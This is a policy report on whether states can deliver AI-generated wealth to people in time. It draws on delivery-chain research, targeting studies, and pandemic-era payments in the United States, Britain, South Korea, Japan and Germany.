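# Can governments distribute AI-generated wealth fast enough? The evidence on administrative capacity

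## What it takes to get public money to everyone

Artificial intelligence may bring very large profits to a few firms while putting many people out of work. Proposals for sharing those profits include a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person), windfall clauses (advance commitments by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large profits), and public wealth funds that invest in AI companies. Most of the debate is about where the money would come from and who would agree to hand it over. But getting the money to people also depends on whether a state can find them, pay them and correct mistakes.

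A government can have the money for a payment and still not get it to everyone. In 2001 Bolivia had a pension with a very simple eligibility rule, since all old people qualified. *Improving Targeting Outcomes through Attention to Delivery Systems*, a chapter by Grosh, Leite and colleagues in a World Bank book on social assistance, reports that the pension reached 70% of the elderly but only 37% of the elderly in the poorest fifth of the population. Some people missed out because they had not heard of it, had no identity papers or lived too far from a pay point. Two years later the figures were 79% and 58%, and they eventually reached 90% for both groups. Grosh and colleagues credit the rise to sustained work on delivery.

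Administrative capacity is a state's practical ability to carry out a policy. It is distinct from the power to raise revenue or pass laws. A state can have plenty of both powers and still be unable to get cash to a villager who has no identity papers.

### The delivery chain

The delivery chain is the series of steps between a decision to pay and people receiving the money. Officials identify people, decide who is eligible, enrol them, pay them and correct errors. *Playbook on Digital Social Protection Delivery Systems* (Karippacheril, Alberro Encinas and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions officials must be able to answer: who is who, who is in need, where they are, how to pay or reach them, and who has already received help.

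To identify people, a government needs a register, which is a list it holds with enough detail to identify or pay the people on it. Registers omit people, list them twice and go out of date. The United States tops up low earnings through the earned income tax credit, which people claim by filing a tax return, so the tax office's files serve as the register. About 20% of eligible people don't receive the credit, according to Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in their introduction to *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation*. Nearly two-thirds of them don't file a return, and many people on low incomes aren't required to. In poorer countries, registers have larger gaps. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, noted that most developing countries had no list of every inhabitant without duplicates, although India had by then spent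 a decade issuing biometric identity numbers to its more than one billion citizens.

To decide who is eligible, a government needs a rule and the facts to apply it. A pension rule may need only a date of birth, but an income rule needs facts that change, and records can be out of date. Indonesia and Peru survey households about every three years to decide who is poor, so someone who has lost a job since the last survey can still be recorded as not poor. Paying someone who is not entitled is called an inclusion error, and failing to pay someone who is entitled is called an exclusion error.

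Officials can enrol people in a programme automatically from existing records. Otherwise people have to claim, and the programme's reach depends heavily on take-up, the share of entitled people who do so. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, sort the obstacles into learning costs (finding out that a benefit exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort spent on paperwork) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of dealing with the state). Herd, Hoynes and colleagues point out that learning costs are likely to be highest for new or rarely used benefits. They cite a study of childless tax filers who had not claimed the earned income tax credit, in which telling people about the credit and what it was worth raised take-up by 31 percentage points. The tax office could reach these people because they had already filed a return.

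Nepal provides a rougher comparison of old and new programmes. Its established pensions for senior citizens and single women reached 85% of those eligible, while its newer child grant reached 50%. The government was still extending the grant across the country, so unfamiliarity with it explains at most part of the gap.

The money then needs a payment channel, such as a bank transfer, mobile money, a card, a cheque or an employer's payroll. By 2024, 75% of the world's adults had an account, according to the World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025). Channels can take years to build. Ethiopia's rural programme paid 18,000 households electronically in 2015 and 1.1 million by 2024, after work to address restrictive regulation, patchy mobile coverage and the lack of digital identity. In rural Zambia, where phone signal can be unreliable, payments run through an app that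 works offline.

Some payments will go wrong whatever the channel, so people need a way to get a wrong decision changed or a missing payment sent. That requires staff with time to look at individual cases and a rule that claimants can check. Governments that rate poverty by formula usually keep the formula secret, because people would otherwise hide assets to fit it. Hanna and Olken observe that, as a result, a villager who hears "you are not on the list" has little to argue with. In an Indonesian experiment by Hanna, Olken and their co-authors, the government mailed identification cards to households eligible for subsidised rice in some villages. Those villages received 26% more of the rice than villages where only the village head had the list.

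*Social Protection Delivery Systems Framework*, a World Bank course by Guven and Almenfi (2024), teaches that the weakest link affects the whole system. Losses also compound from step to step, and recourse is the only step that brings back people lost at the others. If identification, eligibility, enrolment and payment each lose just 5% of the people who got that far, about 81% of entitled people end up with the money (0.95⁴), even though no single step looks bad.

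### Capacity, revenue and political will

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two things people mean by a strong state. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". A Roman emperor had great despotic power but could do little about someone far away. Mann called modern capitalist democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong".

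Administrative capacity is close to what Mann calls infrastructural power, but narrower, because Mann's term also covers taxing incomes at source. Mann also wrote that the modern state can instantly recall a mass of information about everyone. That was a fair description of the people a tax office deals with, but it is less accurate for Americans who earn too little to file, who are among the people an income payment most needs to reach.

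Economists have worked mainly on the revenue side. Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*, treat capacity as an investment that governments make before they know how much they will need it. In their model, a government picks a tax rate *t* that cannot exceed the state's fiscal capacity, *τ*, because people can earn a fraction 1 − *τ* of their returns in an informal sector where they avoid tax. A government raises *τ* by paying, one period ahead, for things like tax administration and compliance monitoring. A similar ceiling, legal capacity, limits how well the state can enforce property rights. A government's current capacity therefore depends on what earlier governments built.

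The model is less useful for understanding how governments pay people. Besley and Persson represent redistribution as a negative tax rate and set no administrative limit on it. A government with the revenue can pay any sum to either of the model's two groups, immediately and without error. This simplification is sensible in a theory of taxation and property rights, but it leaves out the entire process of delivering the money.

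In a later VoxEU column, Besley, Persson and Dann add collective capacity, the ability to provide public goods such as health and education. They sorted 67 countries by state capacities and political violence over 25 years and found three groups, with almost no country moving between them. A government may still be able to improve its ability to pay people before an economic shock, because the groups rest on broad measures and a single programme can improve much faster. In Bolivia, one programme's coverage of the poorest old people rose by 21 percentage points in two years.

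Political will is harder to separate from capacity, because coverage can be low when a government does not want to pay people as well as when it cannot. Arkansas added a work-reporting requirement to Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and more than 18,000 people lost their insurance. One study that Herd, Hoynes and colleagues cite estimated that 95% of them still qualified, because they were working or should have been exempt. Many did not know about the requirement, and those who tried to comply had to use an online-only system that they found hard to navigate. Arkansas had been insuring these people until it added the rule, so a lack of capacity is a poor explanation. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues call such burdens "policymaking by other means".

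### Measuring the delay

Before public money reaches everyone, a legislature has to pass the law, officials have to build whatever register or payment channel is missing, people have to enrol, and the payments have to go out. The first step is political. The others are administrative, and how long they take depends heavily on what already exists. Grosh and colleagues list the factors that speed up or slow down an emergency response: how many people have a unique identity number and a bank account, how recent and relevant the information in the register is, and how capable the staff are. A state that already has widespread IDs and bank accounts, a current and relevant register, and capable staff can skip most of the building.

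A state without them can sometimes still register people quickly. During a severe economic downturn, Lebanon set up a new register of households and signed up half its population within two months, according to the World Bank, which supported the project. By May 2024 the government had paid $205 million to 93,600 households. The money was only for vulnerable households, so most registrants were never going to receive it, but the case still shows that registration speed is a poor measure of payment speed.

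Coverage is the share of entitled people who have received the payment by a given date. A better measure is time to coverage, the number of days from the decision to pay until coverage reaches a stated level. It excludes the time taken to legislate. The stated level matters, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two programmes each make payments at a constant daily rate. Programme A pays 90% of entitled people by day 14 and never reaches the rest, while Programme B pays all of them by day 120.

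| | Programme A | Programme B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage on day 14 | 90% | 12% |
| Coverage on day 120 | 90% | 100% |
| Time to 50% coverage | 8 days | 60 days |
| Time to 90% coverage | 14 days | 108 days |
| Time to 95% coverage | never | 114 days |
| Average wait among people paid | 7 days | 60 days |

Among the people it pays, A is on average more than eight times as fast as B. Including the people A never pays requires assigning them a waiting time, and the ranking depends on the time chosen. If each unpaid person counts as having waited one year, A's average rises to about 43 days, which is still shorter than B's. If each counts as having waited two years, A's average is about 79 days, which is longer than B's. The ranking reverses at roughly 540 days, and facts about the two programmes can't determine which waiting time is right.

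So a useful account of a programme gives coverage at several dates, the level at which coverage stopped rising, and who was still missing. Who was missing can matter most. A did well if the tenth it missed are people with savings, but Bolivia's early figures suggest they would more likely be the poorest. A government can also run both programmes at once if it assigns staff to find the people it has no record of, while it pays those on file within two weeks.

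### Universal and targeted payments

A universal payment takes fewer steps to deliver than a targeted one because officials need less information. They have to know that a person exists, belongs to the population covered and has not already been paid, and they have to know where to send the money. For a targeted payment, they must also judge whether the person needs it. In rich countries officials can usually get income from tax records, but in most developing countries the majority of workers are outside the income tax and the government does not observe what they earn.

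The usual substitute is a proxy means test. Survey staff visit households and record things they can see, such as the roofing material or a refrigerator, and a formula uses these to predict consumption. Hanna and Olken rebuilt the tests that Indonesia and Peru use, with survey data on about 264,000 households in Indonesia and 46,000 in Peru. The formulas used 82 variables for Indonesia and 72 for Peru, and explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in household consumption. Officials can move the cut-off to miss fewer of the intended households, but they will then pay more of the others. To reach 80% of the intended households, the government would also have to pay between 22% and 31% of the households it did not mean to pay. Hanna and Olken measure both errors against a household's actual consumption, so these errors would remain even if every later step worked perfectly.

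A universal payment avoids that problem, but the Indonesian and Peruvian programmes each aim at about a third of the population, so spreading the same budget over everyone would give each recipient roughly a third as much. Dropping the surveys would save little, because targeting costs only 0.8% of the transfer budget a year in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Hanna and Olken also calculated which eligibility cut-off would do the most good with a fixed budget, assuming that extra money is worth much more to the very poor. The best programme for Indonesia pays about 19% of the population and misses 58.2% of the target group, while the best for Peru pays about 18% and misses 52.4%. These programmes do the most good despite missing more than half of the people they are meant for, because the benefit of larger payments to the very poorest outweighs the loss to those left out.

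That is a strong argument for targeting when the budget is fixed and the same people stay poor. Both conditions would be in doubt if AI were displacing workers and producing very large profits. Hanna and Olken acknowledge that a payment to everyone may win wider political support and therefore a bigger budget. They also acknowledge that targeting errors grow when surveys are infrequent and people move in and out of poverty. A survey every three years would miss most of a sudden wave of job losses.

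*Social Protection Delivery Chain*, from the overview of the World Bank book that contains the Bolivian figures, challenges the administrative case for universality. It points out that somebody has to fund a universal system, which also requires the state to assess income or consumption, but in the tax office instead of the welfare office. The objection is right about the total amount of work. It matters less for speed, because a government can pay everyone in March and tax the money back from the better-off the following year, whereas a means test has to come before the payment. Governments can take back little this way where few people pay income tax. In Indonesia, 87.5% of employed people had incomes below the tax threshold, and in Peru 79% did. If the money came from AI firms' profits, the tax office would have to assess some firms rather than every household, but rich households would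 then keep their payments.

Making a payment universal does not guarantee that it reaches everyone either. Bolivia's pension was universal when it missed most of the poorest old people. Hanna and Olken add that in most developing countries a government cannot mail cheques to addresses on file, because most people have neither an address nor a bank account. Some people will therefore have to enrol even when everyone is eligible.

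### The bottleneck claim

The claim that administration would hold up the sharing of AI wealth means that, even with the money available and a law entitling people to it, many people would be paid late or not at all. It can be tested by measuring coverage on successive dates in programmes that had both the money and the law. Near-complete coverage within weeks would count against the claim, and large numbers of entitled people still unpaid after months would count for it. Cases like Arkansas, where officials had a simpler procedure available and chose not to use it, should be excluded or at least counted separately, so each programme has to be checked for such choices. How many people count as "many" depends on the payment. Missing one person in ten would be tolerable for a small tax rebate but very bad for a payment that replaces wages.

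Besides delivery, three main obstacles could be the first to limit how governments distribute AI-generated wealth. Governments may fail to collect enough revenue. The people who control AI may be too powerful to tax by the time anyone tries, as Huang and Manning warn in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. The profits may also arise in one country while the people who need the money live in another.

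A society could bear less delay if incomes fell quickly. In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it within months or a few years, governments would have little time to build new registers or payment channels, so the outcome would depend mostly on those already in place.

The evidence on delivery comes from payments that governments and researchers made for reasons unrelated to AI. The pandemic payments of 2020 and 2021 are the closest to a direct test, because many governments found money and passed laws within weeks and then had to reach people. Guven and Almenfi assert in a course slide that countries that had already invested in delivery scaled up faster, a claim that can be checked against dated records from individual countries. Field experiments, which assign one way of paying to some places and not to others, can show that a particular change in delivery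 caused an improvement, usually within one programme. Official inquiries into failed welfare systems show how errors arose and why nobody corrected them, but they cover only failures serious enough to prompt an inquiry. Basic income trials provide some evidence about paying people every month but little about finding a whole population, since researchers choose whom to enrol. Long-running payments to whole populations, such as Alaska's yearly dividend, show how complete coverage can become after a state has worked on it for years.

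## Pandemic payments in rich countries

Rich countries borrowed the money for the pandemic payments of 2020 and 2021 without much trouble, so how soon people received it depended mostly on registers and payment channels. The payments are still an imperfect test of the bottleneck claim, because legislators wrote some of the delays into the rules.

### American stimulus payments

The United States sent three rounds of stimulus payments through the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Adults with incomes below a ceiling got a fixed sum, and families got more for each child. Most of the dates and totals below come from *Stimulus Checks*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The last row also uses a count from the Congressional Research Service (2020), the deadline in the second law, and an IRS announcement about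 the third round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law signed | 27 March 2020 | 27 December 2020 | 11 March 2021 |
| First payments | 10 April 2020 (day 14) | 29 December 2020 (day 2) | 17 March 2021 (day 6) |
| Maximum per adult | $1,200 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Payments eventually sent | 168.2 million | 152.4 million | 175.8 million |
| Total value | $280 billion | $147.9 billion | $409.6 billion |
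| Near the end | 94% of those payments sent by 5 June 2020 (day 70) | Legal deadline for sending them, 15 January 2021 (day 19) | 96% of those payments sent by 9 June 2021 (day 90) |

The percentages are shares of the payments that the IRS eventually sent, so they leave out people who never got one.

Even the first round was fast by earlier standards. In 2008 the IRS took about 10 weeks to send the first payments after a similar law was signed. That law based payments on 2007 tax returns, which many people had not yet filed. In 2020 Congress saved the agency time by letting it use 2018 or 2019 returns that it already had.

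The IRS first paid people whose bank details it already had. According to the Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*, the first 81 million payments, in mid-April 2020, went to people whose recent tax return the IRS had processed and whose refund it had paid into a bank account. Taxpayers who had owed money that year were just as easy to identify and just as eligible, but the IRS often had no account number for them. Those without one on file could enter their bank details on a website by 13 May or wait for a cheque. By 5 June the IRS had made 120 million payments by direct deposit and 35 million by cheque, with prepaid debit cards making up most of the rest. Officials had expected to post about 5 million cheques a week, and at that rate 35 million cheques take seven weeks.

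In the second round, the IRS reused information collected during the first. By then, people had entered their account numbers, some non-filers had registered, and the IRS had worked out how to use other agencies' records. The Financial Health Network (2021), an American non-profit that studies household finances, estimated that 45% of first-round payments went out in the first wave, compared with 77% in the second round. Based on the totals in the table, that is about 76 million and 117 million payments. By day 27 of the third round, the IRS had sent about 156 million payments, or 89% of the eventual total.

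Delivering the payments didn't take much money. TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS, put the IRS's funding for its entire coronavirus response at $765.7 million as of September 2020. Even spending all of that on the first round of payments would have added less than 0.3% to their cost.

### The people without tax returns

Congress set no minimum income for the first payment, so even people with no earnings were entitled to the full amount. An estimated 12 million eligible people had incomes too low to require a tax return for 2018 or 2019. The IRS set up an online form where they could register.

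By mid-to-late May 2020, six in ten working-age adults at or below the poverty line reported having received a payment, compared with 78% of other potentially eligible adults, according to the Tax Policy Center. The Financial Health Network reported that one in 20 eligible people was still waiting after six months.

It is hard to say how many people the three rounds missed for good. The IRS wrote to about 9 million possible non-filers in 2020, and in May 2021 TIGTA identified about 10 million people who might be eligible. In October 2022, GAO's *Millions of People May Still Be Eligible For COVID-19 Stimulus Payments* (2022) put the number who might not have received their money at 9 to 10 million. That range matches the two older estimates, so it probably isn't a fresh count. GAO had asked the Treasury and the IRS for an updated estimate a few months earlier. The payments had reached around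 165 million Americans, so if the range is about right, 5% to 6% of entitled people were still unpaid two and a half years after the first law. That is close to the share still waiting after six months, which suggests that coverage had stopped rising, much as it did for Programme A in the invented example earlier.

State governments had records of many of these people that the IRS lacked. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2020 that about 9 million of the 12 million non-filers were in households that received food stamps or Medicaid. States run both programmes and had current addresses for most of those households. The main fault was therefore that nobody had connected the registers, and connecting registers is cheaper than building one from scratch.

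Records from Social Security, the federal pension and disability system, allowed the government to enrol millions of people automatically. On 30 March 2020 the IRS had announced that pensioners who did not normally file tax returns would have to submit a simple one. Two days later, after complaints from Congress, the Treasury dropped the requirement and used the Social Security records instead. Law360, a legal news service, reported from interim findings by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration that more than 1 million recipients of Social Security, related benefits and veterans' benefits still had not received the payment, although the IRS held bank details for 585,329 of them. The IRS said it first needed to resolve conditions attached to some of these cases.

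People who had missed a payment also had to go through the tax system to get it, by claiming it as a credit on a tax return. In 2022 the IRS accepted a simplified return from people with little or no income. This worked well for people who were used to filing, but those who had missed a payment because they had no tax return on file still had to file one.

### The monthly child payments of 2021

The third stimulus law also increased the child tax credit and required the IRS to pay half of it in advance, in monthly instalments from July to December 2021. Families received up to $300 a month for a young child and $250 for an older one. The first payment went out on 15 July, 126 days after President Biden signed the law. Most of that wait was deliberate, because Congress had set July as the starting month to give the agency time to prepare.

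The IRS then made about 217 million payments worth $93.5 billion, or roughly 36 million a month, and reached around 84% of American children. The other 16% includes children whose parents earned too much to qualify or chose to take the whole credit at tax time, so coverage of entitled children was higher than 84%. These payments are more useful evidence than the stimulus rounds of whether governments could distribute AI-generated wealth, because a payment meant to replace lost income has to arrive every month. The IRS had never paid most families monthly, but it set up the system in about four months using the files it already had. Payments stopped after December because Congress did not renew them.

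### Unemployment insurance and the $600 supplement

American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a lost wage, up to a maximum that each state sets. The 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands each run their own system. In early 2020 many of these 53 systems ran on software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and in April the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew it.

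In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to everybody's unemployment benefit, aiming to replace the whole of a typical worker's wage for a few months. The more obvious rule was to pay people 100%, or some other fixed share, of their former wages, but the Labor Department warned that many states would need months to reprogram their systems to do that. Adding the same amount to every benefit was much easier. The $600 was roughly the difference between the average wage of people claiming, about $970 a week, and the average state benefit, about $370.

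A flat sum can only match the average. Take a worker who earned *w* dollars a week in a state that pays half of former wages. With the supplement, the share of the wage replaced is

(0.5*w* + 600) / *w* = 0.5 + 600/*w*

which is above 100% for anyone who earned less than $1,200 a week. A worker who had earned $400 got 200% of the old wage, and one who had earned $800 got 125%. High earners ran into the state maximum. Someone on $2,000 a week in a state with a $500 maximum got $1,100, or 55%.

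In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), the economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra applied each state's benefit rules to survey data on earnings. They calculated that 76% of eligible workers could get more from unemployment benefits than they had earned, and that benefits replaced a median of 145% of earnings. After they allowed for taxes and for lost employer benefits such as health insurance, the figures were 69% and 134%. A laid-off shop worker could therefore take home more than a colleague who had kept working. Some economists worried that people would put off returning to work, but later research by the three and their co-authors found only a small effect on how quickly people took jobs.

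Administrative limits changed the supplement as well as delaying it. Congress had the votes and the money for wage replacement, but it settled for a cruder rule because that was what the state systems could run.

States paid the cruder benefit, a flat $600 supplement, sooner than the other new benefits. According to the Labor Department's inspector general, states took an average of 25 days from the passage of the March 2020 law to pay the first supplements. They took 38 days to start paying a new benefit for the self-employed and others outside the regular system, and 50 days to start paying extra weeks to people who had used up their normal entitlement. These averages measure the time to each state's first payment, and many claimants waited far longer. New claims had jumped from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million in the last week of March. In September 2020, a review of California's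 system found about 1.6 million claims waiting for staff to process them, and the state stopped accepting new claims for two weeks to install an identity check.

### Fraud in unemployment insurance

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the benefit for the self-employed, was the weakest point. Employers file wage records with states every quarter, but states had no such records for a freelance driver or a cleaner with several private clients. Congress at first let these applicants certify for themselves that they had lost work because of the pandemic. Criminals used stolen names and Social Security numbers to make claims on a large scale, some in several states at once. GAO attributed the higher risk of fraud to unprecedented demand, the need to act quickly and the addition of four new emergency programmes.

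Estimates of losses to fraud have grown. GAO first estimated more than $60 billion by applying the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for regular unemployment insurance to all the pandemic spending, and cautioned that the method was rough. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) put fraud at between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023. Auditors examined a sample of payments, matched them to other federal databases and modelled what they could not observe. The Labor Department objected that the estimate was probably too high, but GAO stood by it, and the full amount will never be known with certainty.

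By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments, far less than GAO's estimate of total fraud, and had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of that estimate. They had also identified about $50 billion of overpayments that they did not classify as fraud. Many of these went to real people who had misunderstood the rules or received the wrong amount because of a state's error, and states could waive repayment.

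### What each American programme had to know

The stimulus payments and the pandemic expansion of unemployment insurance began under the same law, and both relied on old computers. The IRS keeps its main taxpayer file on software from the 1960s, yet it completed the first stimulus round without a breakdown, and TIGTA titled its audit *Systems Processing Economic Impact Payments Performed Well* (2020). Old software therefore can't fully explain the trouble in unemployment insurance. The amount each programme had to find out about a person explains it better.

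| | Stimulus payments | Unemployment insurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Usually known from an earlier tax return | Supplied by the claimant, often for the first time |
| Income | A past year's total, already on file | Recent wages from employers, or the claimant's word if self-employed |
| Present circumstances | None needed | Why the job ended, and whether the person was still out of work that week |
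| Where to send money | Often the account used for the last refund | Supplied by the claimant |
| How often officials had to decide | Once per round | Every week |
| Errors | About 2% of payments improper | 11% to 15% of spending fraudulent |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable. The stimulus figure is an early one, from September 2020, and includes payments in the wrong amount as well as payments to the wrong person. The unemployment figure covers only fraud, so the total error rate for unemployment payments was higher still. Fraudsters also had more to gain from unemployment benefits, since a false claim could bring in hundreds of dollars a week for months, while a false stimulus claim was worth $1,200 once.

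Even so, the comparison is directly relevant to payments for people who lose their jobs to AI. If the government pays only people who have lost a job, it has to verify that each claimant had a job, lost it and has not found another.

### Britain's payroll records

Britain paid people a share of their wages, which Congress had decided the American states could not do. On 20 March 2020 the government announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, known as furlough. It covered 80% of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, up to £2,500 a month. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), opened the claims website on 20 April, 31 days later, and aimed to pay employers within six working days.

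HMRC could do this because it had required employers since 2013 to report each employee's pay on or before every payday. When a firm claimed, HMRC could check that the employees were real and had been on the payroll before the announcement, and could see what they had earned. Employers passed the money on in the usual pay packet, so workers didn't have to claim anything. By the time the scheme closed in September 2021, it had supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. HMRC has estimated that about 5% of the money was lost to error and fraud, often because employers claimed for people who were still working.

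The scheme ran on payroll records, so it covered only people on the payroll, and its cut-off date shut out many who had just changed jobs. Self-employed people had a separate scheme, which opened in May and relied on tax returns for 2018–19 and earlier, so anyone who had started trading after that got nothing from it. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, estimated that as many as 2.9 million people were not eligible for either scheme. Many had to turn to Universal Credit, the means-tested benefit that the government had been rolling out since 2013. Some of these exclusions were political choices, such as the one for self-employed people with profits above £50,000. The exclusion of the newly self-employed was closer to a limit of the records, because HMRC had no tax return showing what they earned.

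The United States also paid firms to keep workers, through the employee retention credit, which employers claimed on tax returns that they could amend years later. The credit had cost about $283 billion by June 2025. In July 2025, more than five years after the programme began, a law disallowed some of the claims that the IRS had still not paid. GAO has found that the IRS struggles to implement new initiatives of this kind. Both governments paid through employers, but HMRC could check a claim against the previous month's payroll, whereas the IRS often had to judge from a return whether a business had suffered enough in 2020 or 2021 to qualify.

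### South Korea and Japan

In the spring of 2020, South Korea and Japan both decided to pay every household, and both parliaments passed the budget on 30 April. Both countries had a complete register of residents but delivered the money differently, which makes them an unusually clean comparison.

In South Korea, a household of four or more was due 1 million won, then about $800. From 4 May 2020 the government paid some 2.8 million poor households in cash, using the bank details it already held for their benefits. From 11 May other households could apply on the website of their credit or debit card company. The company checked the applicant against the government's list of households and credited the money to their card, usually within a couple of days. Those without a suitable card could collect a prepaid card or vouchers in person. By early June, about five weeks after parliament approved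 the payment, roughly 99% of the country's 21.7 million households had received it. Most households had to claim it, so take-up can be nearly complete without automatic enrolment if the claim takes a few minutes and everybody has heard of the benefit.

Japan promised each resident 100,000 yen, about $930 at the time. Local governments had residents' names and addresses but not their bank account numbers. They mailed a form to every household, and the head of the household returned it with copies of an identity document and a bank book. Staff then typed in the details and checked them.

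People with a My Number card, the national digital identity card, could also apply online, but only about one resident in six had one. Online applications often made matters worse because the website did not compare what people entered with the local register, so staff printed the applications and checked them by hand for misspelt names and duplicates. Many municipalities gave up on the website and asked residents to apply by post. In early June, when South Korea had almost finished, Japan had paid out less than half of its money. It eventually paid more than 99% of households, and in 2021 parliament passed a law that lets people register a bank account with the state for future payments.

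South Korea's and Japan's coverage differed greatly for the first two months, although both governments could identify almost everyone they had to pay. South Korea used a payment channel that private firms had already built and nearly every household used daily, whereas Japan had to create one while people waited for their money.

### Germany's missing account numbers

Germany had a similar gap. Every resident has a tax identification number, but in 2020 the state had no file linking those numbers to bank accounts. During the pandemic it therefore paid people through organizations that already had their bank details. Employers passed on wage subsidies to staff on reduced hours, and the family benefits office added a bonus to child benefit. When energy prices rose in 2022, the government again used employers to pay most workers €300. Pensioners received the same amount in December, about three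 months later, and students did not receive their smaller payment until 2023.

The German government has since built a system for paying residents directly, the *Direktauszahlungsmechanismus* (direct payment mechanism). A tax law passed in 2022 allowed the federal tax office to store bank account numbers alongside tax numbers, and the mechanism has existed since March 2025. By May 2026, the office had account numbers for 16.1 million of the 85.9 million people whose main home was in Germany, or 19%, according to the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Entwicklung des Direktauszahlungsmechanismus* (2026), the federal government's written answer to questions from Green members of parliament. About 94% of these had come from the family benefits office. Fewer than a million people had sent in their own, so childless adults are mostly missing.

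The mechanism cannot pay people without an account linked to their tax number because, the government says, a fully automatic system needs that number to avoid paying the same person twice. The system appears to have enough processing power. According to finance ministry figures from 2025, it can process at most 5 million applications a day, or 85 million in 17 days. In 2026 the government still thought it technically conceivable to process and pay that many within two months. But it declined to say how quickly money would arrive after a vote, because that would depend on the law and on preparations at the tax office and the federal treasury.

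It also had no plan to collect the missing numbers beforehand. It would publicise the scheme once there was a payment to announce, and Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*, a news agency story from September 2026, adds that the government expects millions of people to send in their details then. That is plausible, since people have little reason to do it now and South Korea's experience suggests that they will act quickly for money. But enrolment would start only after the decision to pay, so the time it takes would count towards time to coverage. The people slowest to respond would probably be those with the least contact with the state.

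Germany has already passed up one chance to use its mechanism for direct payments. During the energy crisis of 2026, the government instead proposed that employers pay workers a tax-free bonus of up to €1,000. In a parliamentary question, the Greens cited press reports that ministers had feared delays with direct payments. The upper house initially rejected the bonus, which would not have reached pensioners or the unemployed.

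For now the mechanism can only pay flat amounts, because the federal tax office does not know people's incomes. In September 2026 the finance ministry was drafting a rule for that year's annual tax act that would let the office exchange data with the tax offices of the German states, so that payments could be graded by income from 2027. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the act for 12 November 2026 (Leersch 2026, *Entscheidung über Jahressteuergesetz 2026 und Änderung der Abgabenordnung*). Graded payments would also require a separate law to create the benefit, and the upper house's consent to the rule.

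### Speed against fraud

American unemployment insurance is the usual example of the risk of paying quickly, and its loss of more than $100 billion is serious. Defenders of speed reply that governments can check claims after paying them. A correct decision in August does little for a family that can't buy food in April, whereas the government can recover an overpayment the next year.

The reply holds when a government can identify the people it paid and check their incomes later, conditions that the stimulus payments mostly met. The IRS usually knew whom it had paid and expected them to file a tax return the following spring. With the monthly child payments, it compared the advances with each family's actual entitlement on the next tax return and could reduce the refund if it had paid too much, although Congress protected lower-income families from some repayments.

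A government has to verify a claimant's identity before it pays. When a criminal claims benefits in a stolen name, the state has nobody to recover the money from, which is the main reason states got back so little. GAO's figures count only the government's losses, not the harm to people whose names were stolen. Some of them lost their own jobs and then found that their state would not pay them because a claim already existed in their name.

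Some eligibility checks are quick. Tax Notes, a tax news service, reported GAO's finding that the first three batches of stimulus payments went out under procedures from 2008, with no filter for people who had died. By the end of April 2020, about 1.1 million payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to dead people, according to GAO. The IRS already had a control, updated after a 2013 GAO report, that matched taxpayers' accounts with death records. In early May, Treasury ordered the IRS to filter out the dead, and on 6 May the IRS asked recipients to send the money back, although it had no procedure for receiving it. A computer match against death records the government already held would have delayed payments to the living very little.

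Fraud checks made after payments begin can also do harm if they flag legitimate claims. At the end of 2020, California suspended payments on about 1.1 million unemployment claims that it suspected of fraud. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later found that more than half were legitimate. Those claimants, who had already waited for their benefits to start, had to wait again while they proved their identity.

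It is therefore better to confirm identity before the first payment and check income and circumstances afterwards. This avoids long delays only if the government can confirm identity in seconds. Otherwise, a strict identity check will delay payments to many of the people the stimulus payments missed, such as those who are homeless or have no internet access.

### The American channel in 2026

If Congress voted for another universal payment, it would again rely on the IRS, whose workforce fell from about 102,000 at the start of 2025 to about 76,000 by the middle of that year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, the agency's internal ombudsman. Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration* reports that the agency spent $1.5 billion on modernising its technology in the 2024 fiscal year and paused the work in March 2025. The IRS also has new duties,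 including Trump Accounts, a form of investment account for children. Automatic deposits to people already on file need few staff, so the first wave of a new payment might go out as fast as in 2021. The cuts would matter more for answering telephones, reading paper forms, tracing missing payments and finding non-filers, which is the work needed to get money to the last tenth of the population.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop issuing most paper cheques by 30 September of that year, with exceptions for people who have no access to banking or electronic payments. The IRS began phasing out paper refund cheques at the same time. Cheques were the slow payments in the first stimulus round, and made up 22% of those sent by early June. As more taxpayers give the IRS an account number for their refunds, a larger share of the population would be paid early in a future round.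 But about 4% of American households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. How quickly they would be paid depends largely on how easy the exceptions are to use and whether the Treasury can send out prepaid cards quickly. In 2020 some recipients mistook the cards for junk mail and threw them away.

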